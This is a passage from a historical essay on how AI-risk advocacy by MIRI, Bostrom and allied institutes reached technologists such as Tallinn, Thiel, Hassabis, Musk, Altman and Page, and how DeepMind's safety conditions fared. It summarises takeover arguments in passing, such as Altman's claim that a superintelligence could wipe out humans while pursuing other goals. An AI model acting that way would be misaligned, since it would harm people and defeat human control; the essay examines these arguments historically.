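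Karnofsky wrote this post before the subject was fashionable and named his sources while they were fresh in his mind, so it is strong evidence that the institute and its blogs brought the argument to someone who would later direct a great deal of money. Although the advocacy had persuaded him to take the problem seriously, he said in the same post that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

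### The turn to research

Muehlhauser opened the December 2012 newsletter by declaring "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, and that it now had enough supporters to find researchers among them. It had already spun off its reasoning training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

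The change was also partly an accident. Singularity University offered to buy the Summit in mid-2012, and MIRI would have kept running it if the deal had failed. MIRI (2013) explained that it was doing less public outreach because it was unclear whether more would achieve much, and because the Future of Humanity Institute and the new Cambridge centre were now making the same case with the prestige of elite universities, which MIRI could not match. Mathematics also seemed an easier way into academia than speculation about the future. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read it and commented within hours.

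In 2013 MIRI was starting its research almost from scratch. It ended the year with five full-time staff, one of them a researcher. Muehlhauser thought it had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in the previous twelve combined. In *Assessing our past and potential impact*, published in August 2015, MIRI described its former self as an organisation that "primarily worked on movement growth". Its work up to 2012 should therefore be judged mainly as advocacy, and it is unsurprising that it had produced few theorems.

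Muehlhauser was unusually frank about the outreach MIRI still did in 2013. Its website had about 28,600 visitors a month, and its newsletter had about 10,000 subscribers. Staff gave talks on controlling superintelligence to about 195 people in all, at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook, two smaller companies and a meeting of effective altruists. The talks to effective altruists led to some donations. Muehlhauser knew of no benefit from the others except keeping in touch with existing supporters, and he took this as some evidence that they had failed. He thought explaining superintelligence to strangers at networking events had achieved almost nothing, because the idea was too far from anything they already believed.

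By the end of 2013, the most experienced advocates in the field had concluded that they could not persuade newcomers by making the AI-risk argument directly. This makes it harder to explain why some of the most famous people in technology were repeating the argument within about eighteen months.

### A book and a newspaper article

In the spring of 2014 Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek published an article in *The Huffington Post*. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". If an advanced alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, humanity would do more than promise to leave the lights on, but they thought it was doing little more than that about AI. They wrote that hardly anyone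 was doing serious research on the problem outside MIRI and three other small non-profit institutes, in Oxford, Cambridge and Boston.

MIRI later quoted the article as evidence of outside recognition. Russell's name gave it particular credibility because he had co-written the leading AI textbook and could judge the technical premises himself. But Tegmark had just helped found one of the four institutes, so the article was partly the advocates' own work.

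Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) called it the highlight of a year in which more than 1,000 media pieces discussed the institute's research. In August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A year later, MIRI pointed out that Musk, Gates and Altman all readily cited the book.

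Experts were more divided. The philosopher John Searle argued in a review that computers have no desires, so a machine that wants to harm people is not a real danger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. MIRI published replies to both, and to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Searle's objection misses the part of the argument about machines that pursue a goal without feeling anything about it. Brooks's objection is about timing, and he had access to the opposing arguments, since he had spoken at the 2007 Summit on the same programme as Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

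MIRI did less outreach in 2014 than before, but Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that public outreach on its central concerns had "massively increased", "due mostly to the efforts of others". He named Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and the two newest institutes. MIRI contributed something to Bostrom's success, since his book prominently cites Yudkowsky's ideas and MIRI hosted Bostrom at Berkeley on his book tour. It is hard to say how much, because Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998 and, as a philosopher at Oxford, had access to publishers and reviewers that Yudkowsky lacked.

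### Puerto Rico

On 2 January 2015 about eighty people gathered in San Juan for a long-weekend conference on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organised it and Tallinn paid for it, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge.

The organisers tried to make the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) comfortable for AI researchers who disliked talk of doom. Most of the eleven members of its scientific committee were well-known AI researchers, including Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. Nobody from MIRI was on the committee or among the local organisers, although Timelines Wiki credits MIRI with co-organising the event. One local organiser, János Kramár, had been a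 visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in 2010, so the older group's recruiting had helped the conference, though a list of sponsors would not show it.

No journalists attended, and the organisers promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. They did not announce the conference until it was over, according to a LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The programme opened with law, economics and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Speakers in an earlier session were to leave aside whether machines would have goals of their own. That question came up on the second evening, after two days of talks and two afternoons on the beach, in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks, and Yudkowsky, Legg and Vinge sat on the panel.

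Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that year, saw the conference as the turning point. He wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that he had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are a serious risk, but instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead".

His surprise carries some weight, because he had been arguing with AI researchers and knew their usual objections. But the organisers had chosen the guests, so their agreement could not show what the field as a whole believed. Almost anyone could also have joined a consensus that "many challenges lie ahead". Nobody seems to have asked the guests for their views both before they came and after they left. The promise of privacy that helped them speak freely also makes it hard for outsiders to check what they agreed on.

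### The letter and the grants

The open letter that followed was just as easy to sign. Its signatories recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and called this research "important and timely". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Norbert Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and a signatory did not have to accept any of the four steps of the AI-risk argument. Someone who thought human-level AI impossible could sign because they wanted self-driving cars to be safe. The attached list of research priorities went further in its later parts and cited MIRI's work, but it began with near-term matters such as AI's effect on the economy.

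The mild wording was probably shrewd advocacy. It gave prominent researchers a way to say publicly that AI safety was a respectable subject, and MIRI noticed the difference. Journals and conferences had more than once rejected its papers as interesting but too strangely motivated. By August 2015, it was finding them much easier to publish. But the 8,000 signatures are almost no evidence that the signers believed the arguments about AI risk, because anyone who wanted AI to work properly could sign.

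The clearest result of the conference was the $10 million Musk gave the Future of Life Institute for research grants shortly afterward. According to Soares, Musk gave the money because he was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem. The conference probably showed Musk that there were respectable scientists to fund. It cannot have been what first worried him about AI, because he had been warning the public since the previous year.

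The first awards that summer came to about $7 million, including money that Open Philanthropy added for its own reasons. The recipients included Russell and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new research centre. MIRI, the group that had argued longest for this kind of research, received about $300,000, or about 4% of the money. Its main project won the fourth-largest project grant, $83,000 a year for three years, and a smaller award made up the rest.

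### What MIRI claimed in 2015

MIRI published two assessments of its own influence that summer. Soares posted *An Astounding Year* in July, the day before a fundraising drive began. *Assessing our past and potential impact* followed in August, while the drive was still running. Most of the claims in the two assessments concern what MIRI did, whom its work reached, or what effect it had.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence for it |
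|---|---|---|
| The institute ran conferences and blogs long before the subject was popular | Activity | Programmes and tax filings confirm it |
| The leading AI textbook cited Yudkowsky in 2009, and *Superintelligence* did in 2014 | Exposure | Anyone can check the citations; the writers had read him, whether or not he changed their minds |
| The research priorities document cites MIRI extensively | Exposure | MIRI rushed out its own papers so that people at the conference could cite them |
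| Musk, Gates and Altman cite *Superintelligence* | Exposure | Their public statements, which bear on Bostrom's influence more than MIRI's |
| Tallinn names MIRI as a key source of his views | Effect on one person | His own testimony, and years of donations |
| Puerto Rico was the turning point | Effect | Soares's impressions, and Musk's gift soon afterwards |
| Much of the momentum goes back to early Summits and blogs | Effect | A plausible chain of contacts, with no estimate of what would have happened otherwise |

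MIRI shared credit for the recent success with Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell, Tallinn and their institutes. Its August post also disclosed that all four men were advisers to MIRI, which helped readers see that their praise came from people connected to it. Soares, answering questions online as So8res, attributed the wave of interest largely to the Future of Life Institute and its conference.

Soares made the most ambitious claim in the July post, where he said it was plausible that conversations on blogs and at the first Summits had led, "by one path or another", to much of the momentum MIRI then had. As a rough check, at least sixteen of the 79 people named in the Puerto Rico group photograph had spoken at a Singularity Summit, including Hassabis, Legg, Tallinn, Tegmark, Bostrom and Vinge. The claim would be much less plausible if none of them had.

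The overlap does not support the claim much beyond that. Vinge was writing about superhuman machines before Yudkowsky was an adult, and Bostrom and Legg were also working on the subject before they spoke. The Summit invited all three because they were already interested. Tallinn, however, has said that MIRI shaped his views. He then paid for the Puerto Rico conference, where Musk met the researchers he soon decided to fund. This short, well-documented path is the best support for what Soares wrote. Even so, "by one path or another" is so broad that it would cover almost any early discussion of AI.

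MIRI began the August post by quoting two objections from potential donors. Maxwell Fritz, a trader, accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI was the right group to work on it. He said its appeals named famous people who were worried about AI, but he needed to know whether those people believed in MIRI. He asked why MIRI was not "overflowing with money already" if rich supporters and experts were so convinced. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, asked "why MIRI", and what it could do that Google, with far more money and programmers, could not.

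Both men had noticed that MIRI was using its success at persuasion to support a request for research money. In its reply, MIRI openly acknowledged that it had little other evidence to offer. It advised people who wanted detailed independent assessments of its research to wait for other academics to read it, which might take a year or two. In the meantime, it pointed to seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014 and to how often scholars discussed its ideas. It said it was short of money because large donors are slow to act.

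MIRI (2016) reported raising $1,584,109 in 2015, 28% more than the year before. It also doubled its research team from three people to six. The increase in donations came from new supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, which gave $166,943 in grants, and an anonymous donor, who gave $219,000. Thiel, who had supported MIRI since before its first Summit, stopped giving that year. As the argument spread, donors who accepted it had more and more places besides MIRI to send their money.

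### The return to the public

MIRI went back to advocacy after about a decade. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that their latest research programme had largely failed. MIRI changed its priorities in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set them out in January 2024. The first was to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The second was public communication in support of that aim, and research would usually come third. One colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and would achieve more by convincing AI companies and government scientists than by addressing the public.

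MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had proved more willing to listen than it expected. Bourgon gave two examples. In March 2023 *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on training the largest AI systems, and for a week it was the most visited page on the magazine's website. Later that year Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

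An invitation to the Senate gives access to lawmakers, which is more valuable than the exposure from visits to Yudkowsky's article, but neither is a change in anyone's policy. Bourgon did not present the new mood as MIRI's achievement. He gave much of the credit to the release of ChatGPT and to public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field.

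In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The title sums up their thesis, if "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They asked governments to stop the work altogether. Ten years earlier, AI-risk advocates had gathered 8,000 signatures for a letter that asked for more research and never mentioned extinction, so signing it was not an endorsement of a halt.

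## How individual technologists say they were persuaded

In its 2015 assessments, MIRI named several famous people who worried about AI, but Jaan Tallinn was the only one it could quote as saying that MIRI had shaped his views. In most accounts given since then by technologists, their lawyers and their biographers, the technologist heard the argument from a business contact or read it in a best-selling book, and the argument had reached that contact or book from an advocacy group, either directly or through one intermediary.

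### Jaan Tallinn

By his later accounts, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays online around 2009 and then arranged to meet him. In May 2011 he discussed the Singularity Institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. In the published, edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn called the institute "the first group to bring this problem to my attention".

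Tallinn's testimony is good evidence. He gave it about two years after the event, when fearing superintelligence brought no prestige. He had a reason to praise the institute, since he supported it and Karnofsky recommended charities to donors. But he admitted in the same call that he knew little about its research. He had also programmed for most of his life, so he was better placed than most donors to notice a technical mistake.

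His statement explains how he came across the argument, but not what he would have done without the institute. If he would otherwise have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014 and reacted the same way, the institute reached him about five years early. In those five years he helped found the Cambridge centre and became one of the field's main donors, so even reaching him that much sooner would be a large effect.

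### Peter Thiel

The institute also reached Peter Thiel directly, some years earlier. He was giving it money by the winter of 2005–06. He has said much less than Tallinn about what attracted him, and his motive isn't clear from the gifts alone.

Gizmodo reported, from recordings of a talk on 15 September 2025, that Thiel described a modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. By then, Thiel had large investments in technology companies, and Yudkowsky was asking governments to halt the most advanced AI work. An evaluator would count Thiel as an opponent based on this talk alone, but probably as a convert based only on his 2007 donations.

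### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

In 2010 Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build AGI, but few investors were interested. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under 14, went to a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco house and saw a chessboard in the living room. He said he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to use chess to get Thiel's interest, because he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in the founders' company, DeepMind, and Thiel became its first major investor.

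According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Thiel through the annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Both versions can be true if Yudkowsky introduced them at or around the 2010 Singularity Summit and the party was part of the same visit.

In both versions, Hassabis already had his plan and wanted money for it, and Yudkowsky supplied a contact but did not persuade him of anything. Metz and colleagues report that all three founders had "a connection" to Yudkowsky, which could mean anything from close study of his essays to a few conversations.

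In a 2023 podcast interview, Legg traced his expectation of AGI to a book by Ray Kurzweil, the optimist who had alarmed Bill Joy. He finished his thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, and in 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky, who may well have sharpened his fears, but Legg had not come to the subject through him. Hassabis and Legg both worked at University College London before they founded DeepMind, so Hassabis may have picked up the argument from Legg, though that is a guess. He could equally have met it in science fiction as a boy.

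The founders also had something to gain from voicing concern. According to Metz and colleagues, they were convinced that their understanding of the dangers made them the right people to keep the world safe. That belief is a reason to build the dangerous machine oneself, and it makes a good pitch to any investor who shares the worry. In 2010 the obvious investor to approach was the Singularity Institute's best-known donor.

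### Elon Musk

Hassabis approached Musk next. They met around 2012 at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organised, and Hassabis got a tour of SpaceX. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them. Musk, who had not thought of that danger, was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

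Maureen Dowd had told the story differently in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. In her version, Hassabis said he was working on the most important project in the world, developing superintelligent AI. Musk answered that this was one reason to colonise Mars, since people would need a refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis said the AI would follow them there.

In Metz and colleagues' account, Hassabis gave Musk a new worry, while in Dowd's, Musk was already worried and lost only his escape plan. The original source for both versions must be one of the two men or someone who heard it from them. In April 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a third version, telling a jury that Musk had been concerned since college about computers becoming smarter than people (Michigan Public, 2026). The accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Musk could have wondered about intelligent machines as a student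 and still been startled, some fifteen years later, when he had lunch with a man who was building one.

Musk was already worried about AI shortly before Bostrom's book came out. In June 2014, he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could have a dangerous outcome, and he mentioned the *Terminator* films. But he seems to have picked up some of Bostrom's vocabulary. The day after he recommended the book on Twitter that August, he posted: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence."

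Musk's argument is looser than Bostrom's. In court in 2026, he compared a machine much more intelligent than people to a "very smart child", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said nobody can control such a child once it grows up, but its parents can teach it honesty and integrity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would object that a child, unlike a machine, is born with human instincts that parents can work on. Musk had accepted the conclusion that superintelligence is dangerous without keeping all the reasoning behind it.

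### Larry Page

Musk tried and failed to persuade his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Metz and colleagues, the two men argued after dinner in July 2015, on the first night of Musk's 44th birthday party at a resort in the Napa Valley, and some of the thirty or more guests moved closer to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, which Musk later said was "the last straw".

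Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue in Napa, described Page's side more fully in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Page feared that paranoia about AI would delay a digital utopia, and he thought digital life was the natural next step in evolution. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a similar exchange at a birthday party in Napa, but dates it to 2013.

Musk gave his own version of the conversation with Page under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk dated it to 2015, and The Ringer (2026) wrote that he placed it at Page's home. Musk told the jury that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and that Page had said "that will be fine as long as AI survives".

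| Account | Date and place | Page's position |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | Napa Valley | Digital life is the next step in evolution, and fear would delay a utopia |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in Napa, 2013 | It would not matter if machines surpassed people |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in Napa, July 2015 | People will merge with machines, and the best intelligence will win |
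| Musk's testimony, 2026 | Page's home, 2015 | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived |

Page sounds much harsher in the testimony than in the other accounts. Hoping to merge with machines does not mean accepting the death of everyone alive, though Musk may have thought Page's view led to that. They had been friends for more than ten years, and Musk joked about sleeping on Page's sofa, so they could easily have had the same argument several times. Accounts of how the friendship ended also seem to differ. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party, whereas Musk has said that Page broke with him for hiring Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, for OpenAI. Nearly everything public about the quarrel comes from Musk or from guests at his party.

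In all of these versions, Page understood the argument. A close friend had explained it to him at length in person, and he seems to have agreed that machines would surpass people. Like the young Yudkowsky, he rejected the assumption that this would be a disaster. Page also had a commercial reason not to worry, because Google had bought DeepMind the year before the 2015 party.

### The quarrel and the founding of OpenAI

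Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". The dates make this hard to accept as stated. On 25 May 2015, about a month before the party, Altman emailed Musk to say that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested that Y Combinator might start a "Manhattan Project" for AI. If Page used the word in July, the discussions that led to OpenAI had already begun, and if he used it in 2013, Musk waited two years to act on it.

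The insult may still have made Musk keener. Metz and colleagues report that his dinner with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the party led to OpenAI. By November Musk and Altman were settling details. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that the lawsuit helped make public, Musk tells Altman that the new organisation should be independent of Y Combinator and objects to a pay arrangement that "muddies the alignment of incentives".

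Musk also had a motive for backing OpenAI that did not depend on the AI-risk argument. He testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). People can fear a monopoly on a powerful technology without believing that the technology might escape control. Musk had also lost his stake in DeepMind when Google bought it, and Metz and colleagues write that this angered him.

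### Bill Gates

Gates has said the least publicly about how he came to worry about AI. In January 2015, he wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", that he agreed with Musk and some others, and that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. That March he recommended Bostrom's book at a conference in China.

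Gates did not say that Musk or Bostrom had changed his mind, and he had known about the subject for years. In 2005 he had endorsed a book by Kurzweil, calling Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. Musk and Bostrom may have turned an old interest into a worry, or just made it easier to mention in public. By then *Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), so someone in Gates's position would almost certainly have heard of it.

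When Gates voiced his concern in 2015, he no longer ran Microsoft and had little to gain from the remark. He was worried about machines he expected to be decades away. He was also not easily impressed by AI. Metz and colleagues report that in 2022 he told OpenAI's leaders he doubted that large language models could work and would stay sceptical until one could pass an advanced biology exam.

### Sam Altman

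Altman set out his views in two blog posts in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine would not need to be evil to wipe people out. Most goals could make use of resources that people now use, so it might kill them while pursuing something else, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. He also wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical" as software improved itself. He thought it was sloppy and dangerous to accept these arguments and then ignore them because such machines seemed far off.

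The posts contain several clues about where he got the argument.

- He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic".
- When he discussed safeguards in the second post, he said that people would always be the weak link and referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made well known with his two conversations in 2002.
- He thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, as well as Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, the AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. He thanked Amodei "especially".
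- He recalled learning as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

These details are better evidence than most recollections, because Altman wrote them down at the time and was not trying to explain what had persuaded him. They make it almost certain that he had read Bostrom and was in touch with the head of MIRI, but they do not establish which came first. People usually show a draft to friends after making up their minds, so Muehlhauser may have improved the argument without persuading Altman of it. The lesson from Stanford did not come from any advocacy group.

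Some journalists doubt that Altman was persuaded at all. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Ronan Farrow said that Altman had been very optimistic about technology until he saw industry leaders, including Musk, becoming more apocalyptic about AI. Farrow's colleague Andrew Marantz added that the researchers most capable of building advanced AI were among the most frightened of it. Anyone who wanted to hire them had a reason to sound worried too. Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, argued on Democracy Now! that Altman could not match Google's money or its head start, so he needed a compelling mission to attract talent and public goodwill. PPC Land reported that people who had worked closely with Altman told Hao they did not know what he believed, and Hao found that he tended to agree with whomever he was talking to.

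Hao's theory explains OpenAI's mission statement better than it explains the blog posts. Altman also used the posts to ask governments to regulate superhuman AI and watch the companies developing it, which is an odd way to attract ambitious engineers. But he risked little by asking for this in February 2015, when he had no AI company to regulate. He testified in 2026 that his only financial stake in OpenAI was indirect, through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

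Altman did not mention Yudkowsky by name in 2015, but on 3 February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, he said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman's remark was partly a taunt. Yudkowsky had publicly criticised OpenAI's work two months earlier, and Altman was thanking him for what Yudkowsky most wanted to prevent. The remark is also about interest in AGI rather than fear of it. Still, Metz and colleagues support what Altman said about DeepMind's funding, and as a founder he was in a position to know how OpenAI began. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* later cited the remark as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence but added no new evidence.

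### Who reached whom

| Person | First known contact | Person or text that carried it | Date of the main account | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | About 2009 | Yudkowsky's essays, then Yudkowsky himself | 2011 | Support for a charity he backed |
| Thiel | By the winter of 2005–06 | The Singularity Institute | Gifts from 2005–06, talk in 2025 | In 2025, freedom for companies he invested in |
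| Legg | Before 2008 | Kurzweil's book and his own research | 2011 and 2023 | A reputation as a careful builder of AI |
| Hassabis | By 2010 | Unclear, perhaps Legg | 2023, through reporters | Investors, and the same reputation |
| Musk | College or about 2012 | His own thinking or Hassabis, then Bostrom's book | 2014 to 2026 | In 2026, victory in a lawsuit |
| Gates | By January 2015 | Unclear; he cited Musk and Bostrom | 2015 | Little |
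| Altman | By February 2015 | Bostrom's book and people close to MIRI | 2015 and 2023 | Recruits and goodwill, later a jibe at a critic |
| Page | 2013 or 2015 | Musk | 2017 to 2026, mostly from Musk's side | Google's freedom to build AI |

The best-supported links between these people form several chains:

- Yudkowsky → Tallinn → the Puerto Rico conference → Musk's $10 million for research
- Yudkowsky → Thiel → DeepMind's first big investment
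- Thiel's fund → its conference → Hassabis → Musk → Page, who said no
- Bostrom's book → Musk, Altman and probably Gates
- Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei → Altman's blog posts

Seven technologists voiced or funded some version of the concern. An advocacy group clearly reached two of them directly, Tallinn and Thiel, and only Tallinn has said that it persuaded him. Altman had direct contact with MIRI's head but at the time gave a book most of the credit. Musk probably heard the argument secondhand, from a founder seeking funding from him. Gates is the most likely to have encountered it mainly through Bostrom's book and Musk's publicity, and Legg seems to have reached the concern largely on his own.

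Yudkowsky gave Tallinn an argument and introduced Hassabis to an investor, Thiel. That introduction may have mattered just as much to the spread of the argument, because Hassabis later met Musk at an event run by the fund that had invested in him. Without it, Hassabis might have found other money and met Musk some other way, but probably later. Yudkowsky would then deserve some credit for Musk's concern, even if none of the ideas Hassabis shared with Musk over lunch came from Yudkowsky, and some responsibility for DeepMind.

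Bostrom's book is hard to classify as either advocacy or scholarship. Bostrom ran an institute that existed partly to warn people about such risks, so his readers were hearing from an advocacy group even if they thought of him as an Oxford philosopher. If the book counts as advocacy, nearly everyone in the table had some contact with the groups, but MIRI and its allies reached far fewer people by themselves.

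### How far to trust the accounts

People remember a good line better than its date. Nearly every account of the Page quarrel includes the word "specieist" or something close to it, but the accounts differ by two years on when Page said it, and Musk himself seems to have changed which house it happened in. To judge the effect of advocacy, an evaluator needs to know what someone read first and what they already thought, which are the details people forget most easily. Altman's posts and Tallinn's 2011 call are better evidence than the later stories because they date from close to the time.

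The stories also tend to flatter the people who tell them. Hassabis appears as the man who left Musk speechless. Musk's lawyer says Musk worked the problem out for himself in college. Metz and colleagues observe that the people who say they are most worried about AI are also among the most determined to build it, and justify this by believing that only they can keep it safe. For them, having come to fear AI early and independently is a kind of qualification. Founders therefore have a reason to understate how much a blog essay influenced them, and MIRI had a reason to overstate that influence when it was raising money.

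Musk's testimony is also difficult to rely on because he stood to gain a great deal from it. He was seeking up to $134 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He argued that he had founded a charity to benefit humanity and that his partners had stolen it, so a long-standing, unselfish fear of AI supported his case. While cross-examining Musk, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in control. Musk also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said that was the meeting's purpose, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

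The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so their verdict does not mean they disbelieved him about Page. The judge had also kept the trial away from the dangers of AI. She limited what an expert witness could say about extinction and remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to be building a company in the same field, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). The old emails are probably the most useful part of the lawsuit for a historian, since Musk and Altman wrote them without a jury in mind.

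The largest weakness is that almost everyone in the table is there because he became famous for worrying about AI. Page, who rejected the argument, is included only because his refusal became part of Musk's story. Musk testified that he talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety, and he remembered his brother telling him it was a "buzzkill". If so, he must have put the argument to dozens of rich and well-connected people, and very few of their responses are public. Some of the guests at the fire pit in Napa heard Musk, an unusually persuasive salesman, argue that AI could cause human extinction. According to Metz and colleagues, many of them seemed amused and took it for another of the esoteric debates that break out at Silicon Valley parties.

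## What the persuaded technologists then did

By 2023, technologists who said they feared superintelligent AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, four of the companies trying to build it. Although advocates had won the agreement of prominent people, MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they now regard some of their institute's influence with "ambivalence or regret".

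Advocates might count three things as success: agreement that the risk is real, agreement on the remedy, and action that lowers the risk. A founder can sincerely fear AI and decide that the remedy is to build it himself. He can also ask governments to halt AI development and keep building until they do.

Founders' actions are good evidence of what they believed, especially when they cost the founders money. They are weaker evidence that the founders made anyone safer, because founders who sincerely worried about AI risk could still have chosen a bad plan.

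### DeepMind's conditions

Hassabis used to tell his employees that DeepMind would always be independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues report that he changed his mind after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students auctioned their services to the big technology companies. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis decided he had to sell DeepMind because companies that rich were competing for researchers.

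DeepMind's founders would sell the company only if nobody could use its technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout, but Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. They may have had other reasons to prefer Google, but turning down the bigger payout suggests that they weren't talking about danger only to impress investors.

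The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. The public did not hear about the meeting. According to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, DeepMind was still refusing three years after the sale to say who sat on the board or whether it had ever officially met.

DeepMind's founders evidently wanted a stronger restraint than a secret board. They tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure, like those that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. According to a news report quoted by Slashdot, Hassabis told staff in the spring of 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

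The military condition seems not to have been kept either. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a deal with the Pentagon, and that it then signed one with no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying". The writer resigned over the deal and is hardly neutral, but the account of the contract is a factual claim that Google could dispute.

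The founders accepted that AI was dangerous and were willing to make sacrifices for safeguards. But after they sold the company to Google, the safeguards lasted only as long as Google wanted to keep them.

### OpenAI as a counterweight

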